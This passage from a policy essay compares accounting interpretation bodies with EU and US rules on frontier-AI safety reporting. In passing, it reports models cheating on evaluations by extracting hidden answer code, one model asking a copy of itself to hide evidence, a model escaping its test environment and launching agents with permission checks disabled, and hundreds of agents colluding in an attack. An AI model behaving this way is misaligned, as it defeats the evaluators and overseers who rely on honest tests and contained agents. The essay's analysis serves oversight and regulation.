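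Herdman's own testimony supports part of this. He listed "demands for a single answer to every question" among the causes of detailed rules, along with changes in business and the exceptions FASB granted to get unpopular standards adopted. Companies have good reason to make such demands. Stearns complained that the SEC had recently claimed a company could follow GAAP fully and still break securities law. He agreed that companies must respect the intent of GAAP as well as the letter, but he thought the SEC was using enforcement to avoid fixing the rules.

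The 3 per cent test fits both accounts. The SEC's staff had left room for judgement, so nobody had to invent a rule without a principle behind it. But a company choosing how much equity to raise wants a number, and so does an auditor defending that choice. Once a ruling contains a figure, adding "depending on the facts" may do little to stop people relying on it.

Long-term energy contracts caused the opposite problem, because their reported value depended on a judgement outsiders could not check rather than on a percentage companies could draft around. Companies reported these contracts at market value, which is sensible when a market exists, but for long contracts there was often no market, so companies built models to estimate the value. Stearns objected that companies treated these models as trade secrets and neither disclosed the assumptions nor had them audited. Suppose a trader agrees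 to buy a million megawatt-hours a year for ten years at $30 each. If its model assumes an average price of $33, it can report a gain of $30 million, before discounting, on the day it signs. If the model assumes $31, the gain is $10 million.

Herdman accepted that companies following principles would record some similar deals differently, but he believed the differences would not be material. He gave no evidence for this, and the two hauliers with charging posts show how he could be wrong, since their honest readings produced very different profits. A numerical threshold does less harm when it measures what the principle is about. The pending 70 per cent test for electricity contracts at least measures how much electricity a company takes, whereas 3 per cent of capital was a poor measure of who would bear a loss.

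### The safeguards and their costs

A narrow ruling does less damage if it is wrong. The task force left single-lender loans out of its debt exception because a borrower and its only lender can easily negotiate the old and new loans as a single deal. But companies whose cases fall just outside a narrow ruling still have no answer, and they may apply the nearest ruling instead. The SPE guidance had developed around leases, and companies applied it to other transactions because they had little other guidance. A narrow ruling is therefore safer if it also specifies whether companies may apply it to similar cases.

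Board approval means that people who did not write the answer review it. When FASB reviewed the debt exception, it noticed that "original contractual terms" could cause trouble for a borrower that had already amended its loan, so it deleted "original". It also replaced "normal" marketing process with "customary", a word the Codification already used. These corrections were useful, but the draft did not appear until six months after the panel's vote. Board approval also offers limited protection against deeper mistakes. All seven board members voted to publish the debt proposal, and the board set it aside less than a year later.

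Public comment can expose problems that neither the panel nor the board has seen. FASB allowed 30 days for comment on the debt draft, which is short compared with the months on either side of it. Comment protects people only if the final rule resembles the draft, and the board changed the scope of Interpretation 46 so much that a second round would have been justified. A second round would have delayed the end of the 3 per cent test by some months. With the Enron scandal still in the news, FASB judged that delay worse than going without more comment, and then spent much of 2003 explaining and revising the interpretation.

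A good interpretive panel should send a question up to the board if the answer needs a new principle. This works badly when the board has no deadline, because companies go on using either the flawed answer or several different ones while it deliberates. Herdman wanted the SEC to be able to set FASB a deadline, even one as short as 180 days, and to act itself if FASB made no progress on important questions. He also advised FASB to split large projects and finish the urgent parts first. Dingell added that Congress shared the blame for the delays, because its members had repeatedly told FASB to study controversial proposals again.

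Conflicts between a general rule and its applications are easier to notice when every answer is in the Codification. In the 1990s, an accountant working on a special-purpose entity had to combine the 1959 consolidation rule with several task force issues and staff announcements. But a percentage in the Codification has the same authority as the principle beside it and is hard to remove. Removing the 10 per cent debt test, for example, requires a full FASB project.

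A different approach is to publish worked examples and leave the rule alone. FASB proposed this on 18 August 2026 for stablecoins, crypto tokens whose issuers aim to keep each one worth a dollar. Companies had been treating digital assets in different ways, and the question was whether some could count as "cash equivalents", which are short-term investments that a company can readily turn into cash with very little risk of a change in value. The proposal keeps that definition and adds three examples, which the law firm Mayer Brown summarised on Mondaq (2026):

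| | Holder's way to get cash | Issuer's reserves | Cash equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | Can redeem from the issuer at $1 on demand, without significant fees or restrictions | Segregated cash and Treasury bills of three months or less, covering every coin | Yes |
| Case B | Has no right to redeem from the issuer and expects to sell to others at about $1 | Not the deciding point | No |
| Case C | Can redeem from the issuer | Crypto assets and gold | No |

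A company with $20 million in the bank and $50 million in stablecoins would report $70 million of cash and cash equivalents in Case A and $20 million in Case B. In Case B, it might well be able to sell the coins for $50 million the same day, but nobody would have promised to pay that price.

The examples give reasons as well as results, so an accountant can apply them to the many possible coins that match none of them. For example, an issuer might hold nine-tenths of its reserves in Treasury bills and the rest in gold, or redeem coins only once a week. But a cautious auditor may approve only coins that match Case A, and issuers may design their coins to match it. Case A would then work much like a bright-line rule, though a fairly harmless one, because a firm right to a dollar and safe reserves are what make a coin resemble cash.

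The proposal would also require every company to disclose the main components of its cash equivalents and the amount of each. An investor who disagreed with the classification could then subtract the stablecoins from the total. FASB is asking for comments until 19 November 2026, including on whether companies can apply the examples in practice.

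## Questions that AI safety reports leave open between model versions

FASB took about fifteen months to turn the question about preferred dividends into a rule. Frontier AI models change much faster. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that measures AI progress, found that the lead on its index of model capabilities changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median leader kept it for about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would have changed about nine times while FASB worked on that rule. A new leader may be only slightly better than the old one and bring no new hazard, but with every release, readers have to ask whether the last safety report still describes what the developer is selling.

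### What developers must report, and when

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets the most detailed reporting duties. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report describes the model and its versions, the tests and their results, the safeguards, and the developer's reasons for judging the remaining risks acceptable. The developer publishes a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce those risks.

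The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its reasons for accepting the risks. The Code's examples include further training, access to additional tools, more computing power when the model runs, serious incidents and better testing methods. If the developer deliberately makes such a change to the model, it must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change. Otherwise, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish them.

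California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted by the law firm Goodwin, 2025). The report lists basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses, according to ZwillGen, another law firm. Steptoe adds that the report also summarises the risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators, and that developers may redact trade secrets. New York's RAISE Act has the same trigger. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

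| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Published July 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main report | To the AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | Public | Public |
| Due | By market release; up to 15 business days later if the developer sends an interim report and the AI Office accepts its good faith | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment |
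| Trigger for another report | Reasons for accepting the risks "materially undermined"; for the most capable models, normally every six months as well | New or "substantially modified" model | New or "substantially modified" model |

Much depends on how developers interpret "substantially" and "materially". In New York, large developers must publish a safety framework that covers when their models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Each developer can therefore write a test that suits its own products. Two developers could make the same change, follow their own published tests, and disagree about whether it requires disclosures.

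The two developers described earlier leave a trained network unchanged but let it work unattended for hours and operate other software. The Code is fairly clear about this case, because it lists additional tools among the changes that can require an update. The American wording supports two readings. One developer could argue that a modified version means a retrained network, while the other could argue that the version counts as modified because customers are getting a very different product.

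### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. They have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Fable 5.1 is for general use, and its filters block risky requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of those filters in Mythos 5.1 for vetted customers.

A single report is sensible here, and the Code supports it. Under the Code's glossary, versions with different safeguards are versions of one model, and the developer must describe how the versions' safeguards and risks differ.

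Anthropic's description of the difference is hard to follow, though. In the summary, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive safeguards", but in the section on testing it writes that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards". The first phrase probably refers to what vetted customers receive and the second to what the testers used, but Anthropic doesn't explain this.

Anthropic also had to decide which results apply to both products. It published no cybersecurity scores for Fable 5.1 because the filters usually pass flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable's performance is "nearly identical" to that model's. For the previous pair, by contrast, Anthropic tested how far Mythos 5 behaved as intended and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly because the underlying model was the same.

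Both inferences are reasonable, since training shapes how a model tends to behave and filters limit what users can get from it. But the first holds only while the filters work, and Anthropic considers bypassing them extremely difficult but possible. The second is weaker if a safeguard works by changing the model's behaviour.

Fable 5 briefly had a safeguard of that kind. If a user wanted help developing frontier models, Anthropic planned in some cases to make the answers less useful without telling the user, for example by rewriting the prompt or steering the model internally. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company dropped the secrecy within 48 hours, after strong criticism. Anthropic then revised the system card and listed the changes. It also removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguards.

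It is unclear whether the corrected product was a "substantially modified version". The change concerned how a safeguard worked, and the new safeguard was more open with users, so a revised card seems enough. A stricter reading could slow down repairs, because under the Code a deliberate change that triggers an update has to wait for a new assessment, and the Code sets out at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model tests. Developers do not have to repeat tests that are still valid, but they would need to know which filter changes count.

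Some versions of a model never reach customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in filtering that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, which Anthropic disclosed in an August 2026 risk report. The Code requires a Model Report to describe the versions "used" as well as those sold, so a version that only contractors use belongs in the report.

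### Which score to report

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had trouble estimating the "50 per cent time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated (METR, 2026). This horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same kind of test software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

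| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Estimate beyond the range the tasks can measure |

How testers score cheating can greatly change a model's success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 70 per cent if it counts as success. If the testers leave out the four tasks on which it cheated, the rate is three out of six, or 50 per cent.

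METR's usual method is a good way to judge how much work a model can do without cheating. But it may understate the hazard, because a model that can break into its own test has shown a skill that a safety report should cover. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR without data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

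The way cheating is scored can change how a model compares with its competitors. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos when cheating counted as failure. Under the Code, a developer has to report all results relevant to the risks and explain how it scored them, so it would have to give all three figures. A developer that only has to publish a summary could give just one of them.

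Comparison is even harder when developers supply different evidence. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mostly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days. The findings Anthropic published in its system card contain no time horizon, so readers cannot compare the two models on that measure.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that presents a test to the model and carries out its actions. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's benchmark of interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, while the foundation treats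 the lower score as the one to use when comparing models.

Anthropic handled the harness differently for ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in attacking the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It used the benchmark's uniform harness and published results for two modes. Mythos 5.1 captured an average of 11.80 of the 16 capability markers in a single uninterrupted attempt, and 12.61 when the harness prompted it to keep trying if it stopped early.

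A uniform harness is better for comparing models, but what users could do with a model matters more in a safety report, and the developer's best harness gives a better idea of that. The Code similarly requires testers to match the tools they expect users to have and the skills of people who might misuse the model. If customers can use the features behind Astra's higher score, an assessment of what they could do with Astra should use those features too.

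### When a developer is unsure about a threshold

A safety framework sets thresholds, which are levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, for example, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic judges in the summary of its card that Mythos 5.1 has this ability. Later in the card, Anthropic writes that this is "difficult to say with full confidence" and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having the ability. Mythos 5.1 gets the same safeguards, so the difference in wording has little practical effect.

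Anthropic handled another uncertain result differently. A variant of Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals scored within the range for a higher threshold on harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as "inconclusive" because the test used simulated people and appeared too easy to distinguish between strong models. There are good reasons to treat the two cases differently. The evidence on weapons included expert reviews as well as automated tests, and an error there could be catastrophic. Still, it is hard to predict from these decisions how Anthropic would treat the next uncertain result.

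OpenAI faced a similar question about cyberattacks. On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported, it announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in its framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. More than three weeks later, on 1 September, it designated Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

Both companies sensibly strengthened or kept safeguards while they were still unsure. But a reader would probably conclude that Anthropic's model had crossed its threshold and that OpenAI's, in August, had not. The two companies described their doubts differently, and a table that recorded only "crossed" or "not crossed" would not show this difference.

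The Code addresses such doubts with a safety margin, which must allow for uncertainty in the tests and for later improvements in the model. Suppose a developer sets a test threshold of 60 per cent, and its model scores 55 per cent with a possible error of eight points either way. The developer must treat the model as having crossed the threshold if the margin is ten points, but not if it is three. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", which its glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose, so two developers with the same result could reach different conclusions.

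Outside testers may not settle whether a model meets a developer's threshold either. METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. But when it examined similar abilities in Mythos 5.1, it said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. METR also disclosed that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information, though METR changed none of its conclusions because of OpenAI's review.

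### Models that only the developer uses

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a model it called "Model 2" and had no plans to release. Employees used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions that it trains and tests internally.

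Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of work that Anthropic's researchers do, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. This appears to be the test called CoBench in the later system card, where Anthropic estimated that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85 per cent. Model 2 was well short of that, but readers of reports on released models would have underestimated how capable a model Anthropic was using in its own research.

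The American laws do cover internal use. According to Mayer Brown (2025), SB 53 requires a developer's framework to address how it assesses risks and safeguards when it decides "to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". If the statute itself makes this distinction, internal use does not count as deployment, and a model like Model 2 needs no public transparency report. Large developers must instead send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months by default, but Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that a developer may specify another reasonable schedule.

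In Europe, whether an internal model must be reported depends on whether it counts as a separate model. A developer must write a Model Report once it puts a model on the market, so a separate model that stays inside the company does not need one. But a report on a released model must also describe the versions of it that the developer uses. Model 2 therefore belongs in the Mythos 5 report if it is a version of Mythos 5, but might not appear in any report if it is a different model. The Code does not specify how much extra training turns a version into a new model.

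Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in a broader risk report, which it publishes every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The 186-page August report covered events up to 15 July, a month before publication. The disclosure is useful, but that one-month gap is more than half the median time a leader stays at the top of Epoch's index.

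### Hazards that fit no category

The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A group of AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, can create a hazard that no single agent does. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a cybersecurity test in July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

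A report could describe that attack under cyberattacks or loss of control, but a developer using either heading would not necessarily test what hundreds of copies can do together. The Code lists "colluding" with other AI systems, and interactions between AI systems, as possible sources of risk. Developers must therefore consider how copies might act together, but they decide whether that risk needs its own scenario and threshold.

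Developers have so far reported smaller incidents of this kind in different places, so a reader would have to check several to find out how each company handles groups of agents. OpenAI told METR that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour, and METR mentioned these attempts in its public account. Anthropic reported in its own card that Mythos 5.1 had, very rarely, launched helper agents with permission checks disabled. It put this under alignment but put its results on teams of agents under capabilities.

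The American laws define catastrophic risk by its results. California's threshold, according to Goodwin, is one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that damages property worth more than $1 billion. The model must also have contributed in certain ways, such as by helping with weapons or escaping its developer's control. New York excludes harm done in combination with other software if the frontier model "did not materially contribute", according to Davis Polk. If hundreds of copies of one model cause damage together, that model probably contributed materially, but if the damage comes from agents from five developers, each developer could argue that its own model's part was too small to count.

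New York's definition of a safety incident covers certain cases where a model subverts its developer's controls, but excludes those that occur in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", as quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a weakness in its test environment to read files beyond it. The exclusion would clearly apply if the testers had wanted to see whether the model would escape. It is less clear whether it would apply to a test of hacking skill in which nobody expected the model to attack the test environment. The incident would probably not qualify in either case, because the definition also requires a materially increased catastrophic risk and Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

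### Which questions need a new rule

A question that needs a new rule in the United States can need only an interpretation in Europe, because the Code has more detail for an interpreter to work with.

| Question | What existing text supports | What would need a new rule |
|---|---|---|
| One model, two sets of safeguards | EU: one report that describes both versions | Nothing further |
| Same network with new tools | EU: an update if the change is material | US: a common test of "substantially modified" |
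| Cheating on a test | EU: every relevant result, with the scoring method | Which figure to compare with a threshold |
| Choice of harness | EU: match likely users and misusers | A common harness for comparing developers |
| Uncertain threshold | EU: apply a safety margin | The size of the margin |
| Model used only internally | California: risk summaries to the state | A public report; in the EU, a Model Report for a model never sold |
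| Many agents acting together | EU: consider it as a source of risk | A separate category with its own tests |

Some entries in the last column are close calls. Under its own terms, the Code should be interpreted according to its purpose, the assessment and reduction of systemic risk, partly because AI is developing quickly. But the Code ties the Model Report to market release, so an interpreter who required one for a powerful internal model would be changing the rule, even though one could argue that the Code's purpose supports this because such a model may be more dangerous than anything on sale. Reading "versions" broadly enough to include Model 2 in the report on Mythos 5 would be easier to justify, because the Code already requires developers to describe versions they use.

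A common test of "substantially modified" would also be a new rule in New York, even if it were written as a definition. The law requires large developers to explain how they decide which changes count, so a common test would take away their choice of method. Worked examples would interfere less with that choice. They could cover a model that gains new tools and a model whose filters change, each with an explanation of whether the developer should publish a new report and why.

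## Who interprets AI reporting rules today

A developer that is unsure what it must report in Europe can turn to the European Commission, which publishes guidelines on the AI Act, answers questions online and meets the companies that signed the Code of Practice. In the United States, developers mostly decide for themselves what the state laws mean, and may learn that they were wrong only when a state sues them. Neither Europe nor the United States yet has a body that does for safety reports everything the Interpretations Committee does for accounts.

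### Guidelines that bind nobody but guide enforcement

The most important document is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Developers do not have to follow it, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office, and it will use the guidelines to do so. FASB's task force once had similar influence through the SEC.

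The guidelines carry more weight now that the Commission can impose penalties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models itself, require safeguards, recall a model from the market and fine its developer. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

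The guidelines contain bright lines, which the Commission used carefully. To identify a general-purpose model, it asks whether training took more than 10²³ computing operations and whether the model can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission had proposed a different number of operations in the consultation, but changed it because some of its reference examples were small research models that it came to consider unrepresentative.

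A model can pass this test and still fall outside the rules. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer uses 10²⁴ operations to train a model that only transcribes speech. The model exceeds the threshold and produces text, but it is not a general-purpose model because it can do only one narrow task. The SEC's staff also qualified the 3 per cent test for special-purpose entities, but people largely forgot the qualification. Worked examples like the Commission's are probably harder to forget, because they describe a specific case in which the test gives the wrong answer.

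### One clarification: when does a model become a new model?

Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful models should assess risks throughout a model's "lifecycle". But a developer may retrain a network, compress it, merge it with another or use it to train a smaller one, so it can be hard to tell whether the result is the same model or a new one. The Commission addressed this difficulty in its 2025 guidelines.

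The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Commission opened a public consultation on the guidelines on 22 April 2025 and closed it on 22 May. It presented an earlier version to the member states on 30 June and published the final text on 18 July, 87 days after the consultation opened. That was quick by accounting standards for a document that settled many questions at once, but developers had waited almost a year since the Act became law, and they had only 15 days to adjust before the reporting duties began to apply.

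The Commission says a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the main training on a large body of data that gives the model its general abilities. Whatever the developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle. Different tests apply when another company modifies the model.

This makes it easier to classify Anthropic's unreleased Model 2, because the amount of extra training no longer matters. Model 2 counts as a version of Mythos 5, and belongs in its report, only if both came from the same pre-training run. This assumes that the AI Office interprets "model" in the Code as the Commission does in the Act, which seems likely because the Commission wrote the guidelines to complement the Code.

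Pre-training is a convenient test because a developer knows when it started a large run, but it is a poor measure of hazard. Later training can make a model far more capable without creating a new model under this test, while a new pre-training run may produce something weaker than what is already on sale. This matters less than it might in Europe, because the developer must keep assessing the model's risks throughout its lifecycle.

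The test is also unclear when a developer merges two networks that it pre-trained separately, since the result descends from both runs. The Commission does say how to count the computing power, which is to add the two runs together. If each network took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the merged one counts as 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the 10²⁵ at which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk and imposes stricter duties. But if a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation, the large model's own training does not count, only the computing used to train the smaller model and to generate any private training data. A developer close to the threshold therefore has a reason to prefer distillation.

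Estimates near the threshold are also imprecise, because the Commission accepts an error of up to 30 per cent. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵.

The Commission seems to have been filling a gap in the Act more than interpreting it. The passages it relied on mention the lifecycle without fixing a starting point, and the Commission chose a practical one. The Interpretations Committee would have had trouble presenting such a choice as something an accounting standard already contained. In the Commission's favour, it consulted the public first and presented the answer as its own understanding, which the Court can reject. It has promised to review the guidelines when experience makes this necessary, but has set no date.

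### Questions from one company

Smaller questions go to the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, which compiles its published answers from webinar queries and stakeholders' submissions. In one answer, the Commission takes the view that the Act's existing definitions cover AI agents, and that a model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk. The Commission calls these considerations "only preliminary", and does not explain in the answer how a developer should report on hundreds of agents that act together.

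A developer can get a binding decision on one question, whether its model poses systemic risk. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10²⁵ operations, and it may argue at the same time that the model is an exception. If the Commission intends to reject the argument, it sends the developer a draft decision and lets it respond. The final decision includes reasons. The developer must keep complying in the meantime, so it gains nothing by prolonging the argument. If the Commission has designated a model on its own initiative, the developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment.

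The guidelines describe no similar procedure for questions about a report's contents, such as whether new tools have "materially undermined" its reasoning. The Commission instead encourages developers to stay in close informal contact with the AI Office. A quick private reply helps the company that asked, but a competitor with the same question may never learn of it, or may get a different reply. Readers of the two companies' reports would not know about either conversation.

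### The signatories' taskforce

The closest European counterpart to FASB's task force is the Signatory Taskforce, which is meant to help companies apply the Code consistently. The AI Office chairs it, and its members are signatories that chose to join. Most signatories have joined, according to *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance with General-Purpose AI* (Werner, 2026). The AI Office must convene it at least once a year, and members can ask for more meetings. They discuss how to carry out the Code's commitments and may comment on draft guidance, but their comments do not replace public consultation.

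The taskforce had met four times by 17 July 2026. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes the July discussion of "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover the possibility that a developer will go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has released something potentially unsafe. The AI Office told members to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

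This interpreted a disputed point in time to be useful. But a developer still has to decide what is exceptional and which safeguards are appropriate. The AI Office also publishes only high-level summaries of the meetings, subject to commercial confidentiality, so outsiders may see the conclusion without the reasons. By contrast, an accountant who disagrees with an agenda decision can read the argument and look for cases where it does not apply.

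The taskforce has no members who represent the readers of safety reports, though it may ask outsiders for their views. FASB's panel likewise had no investors in 1984. Many of the taskforce's potential members also have no safety reports to write. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories of the full Code, including the telecoms company Fastweb and the software company ServiceNow, but the safety chapter matters only to the few that build the most advanced models. xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

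A company that does not sign the Code must show that it complies with the Act in some other way, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's. It can also expect more requests for information. The Code therefore influences companies that have not signed it, but the taskforce cannot represent them.

### How an answer could enter the European rules

The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Office may propose a streamlined procedure for updates, and it can issue guidance on the Code's concepts between reviews. Counting from the Code's publication in July 2025, the first review should take place by July 2027. The lead on Epoch's index would change about 15 times in those two years if it kept changing at its recent pace.

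Signatories can also decline an update to the Code, whereas every company that reports under US GAAP must follow FASB's changes to it. When the AI Office changes the Code, it invites signatories to sign the new text, and any of them may withdraw at any time. An unpopular clarification could leave some developers on the old version and others on the new one, making their reports harder to compare than before. The Commission could avoid this by approving the Code through an implementing act, which would make it valid throughout the EU.

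The Code is meant to be temporary. Formal European standards should eventually replace it, and a developer that follows them will be legally presumed to comply with the Act. Farrell and Emborg (2024), in *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, note that such standards often take up to three years. Standards committees can give an answer more legal weight than the taskforce, but they are no faster than the accounting boards whose delays created the need for interpretation.

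The Commission can act more quickly on the numerical thresholds because the AI Act lets it adjust the 10²⁵ figure and add other indicators without a new law.

### California leaves the tests to the auditors

From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of terms such as "frontier model", but only the legislature can change them. The review concerns which models and companies the law covers, so the department does not have to address when a model counts as "substantially modified".

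California came close to creating a body to write detailed tests. An earlier version of another bill, SB 813, would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The commission would have published minimum standards for checking compliance with state law, and advanced standards based on emerging best practice. Amendments of 24 August 2026 removed the commission and its standards. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed the removal in a letter to legislators but argued that even the remaining framework was premature.

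CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final law, which dates from 9 September 2026. The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide who can qualify as an "independent verification organization", an auditor with proven expertise in AI risks. The agency sets criteria for competence and independence, and each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. Developers do not have to hire these organizations.

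Two approved organisations could therefore examine the same model, count its cheating on tests differently and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking the law. Each must send the agency and the legislature an annual summary of its methods, so someone comparing the summaries could discover the difference later. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing developers. These groups advise on the criteria for auditors but do not rule on cases.

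The legal force of the auditors' conclusions shrank as the bill progressed. In the first AI version, certification would have been a defence for a developer sued for harm. In a later version, it created a presumption of reasonable care, which the other side could try to rebut. Under the final law, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. This change was sensible as long as each auditor chooses its own methods, because a strong defence would have rewarded developers for finding the most lenient auditor.

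A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 only auditors on a state register may sell audits of the controls that AI developers need to comply with state law. They must be independent, and may not negotiate for a job with a client while auditing it. The agency can write regulations to carry out this law, but these can cover only audits, not SB 53's reporting duties. Auditors checking compliance with SB 53 may have to decide what "substantially modified" means, and they may disagree.

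### Other American bodies

The office that New York's RAISE Act creates to oversee large developers could become the first American body to interpret these duties regularly. It has no record yet because the act does not take effect until January 2027. Illinois will require audits from 2028. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for external auditors. Auditors working under these arrangements will need to interpret the terms, and they are not required to reach the same interpretation.

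Several bodies without legal power could also shape the answers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models in cooperation with developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, publishes advice on testing and risk management. If either recommended one way to score cheating, most developers might well adopt it, as companies adopted the accountants' unofficial guide to bitcoin. A voluntary guide works less well when differing commercial interests lead developers to disagree.

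Independent evaluators such as METR face such questions every time they test a model, and they often publish their reasoning. But they depend on developers for access and sometimes for resources. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The investigation also relied on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. This dependence doesn't make METR's findings wrong, but it does make an evaluator an awkward final judge of what the company supplying it must report.

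The Commission is aware that outside evaluators may use inconsistent methods at first. It plans to monitor this and, if necessary, work out a common approach.

### The five functions compared

The last row of the table gives the Interpretations Committee's agenda decisions for comparison.

| Body or procedure | Who may ask | Who decides | Is the answer published? | Does it bind? | Does it become part of the rule? |
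|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission guidelines | The public can comment; the Commission chooses the questions | Commission | Yes, with reasons | No, but it guides enforcement | No |
| Service Desk answers | Stakeholders can submit queries | Commission | Yes, for the queries it selects | No | No |
| Decisions on systemic risk | The developer concerned | Commission | The developer receives the reasons | Yes, for that model | No |
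| Signatory Taskforce | AI Office and members | Members discuss; the AI Office gives its view | High-level summary | No | Only through later guidance or a new Code |
| SB 53 definitions | The state starts the review each year | Legislature, after the department's advice | Yes | Once enacted | Yes |
| California's verification organisations | A developer that hires one | Each organisation | Annual summary of methods | No, but a court may consider the audit | No |
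| Evaluators such as METR | Usually the developer, by agreement | Evaluator | Often | No | Only if a rule-maker adopts it |
| Agenda decisions in accounting | Anyone with an interest in the accounts | Committee, unless four IASB members object | Yes, with reasons | In effect, yes | No, but the IASB updates or withdraws them when the standard changes |

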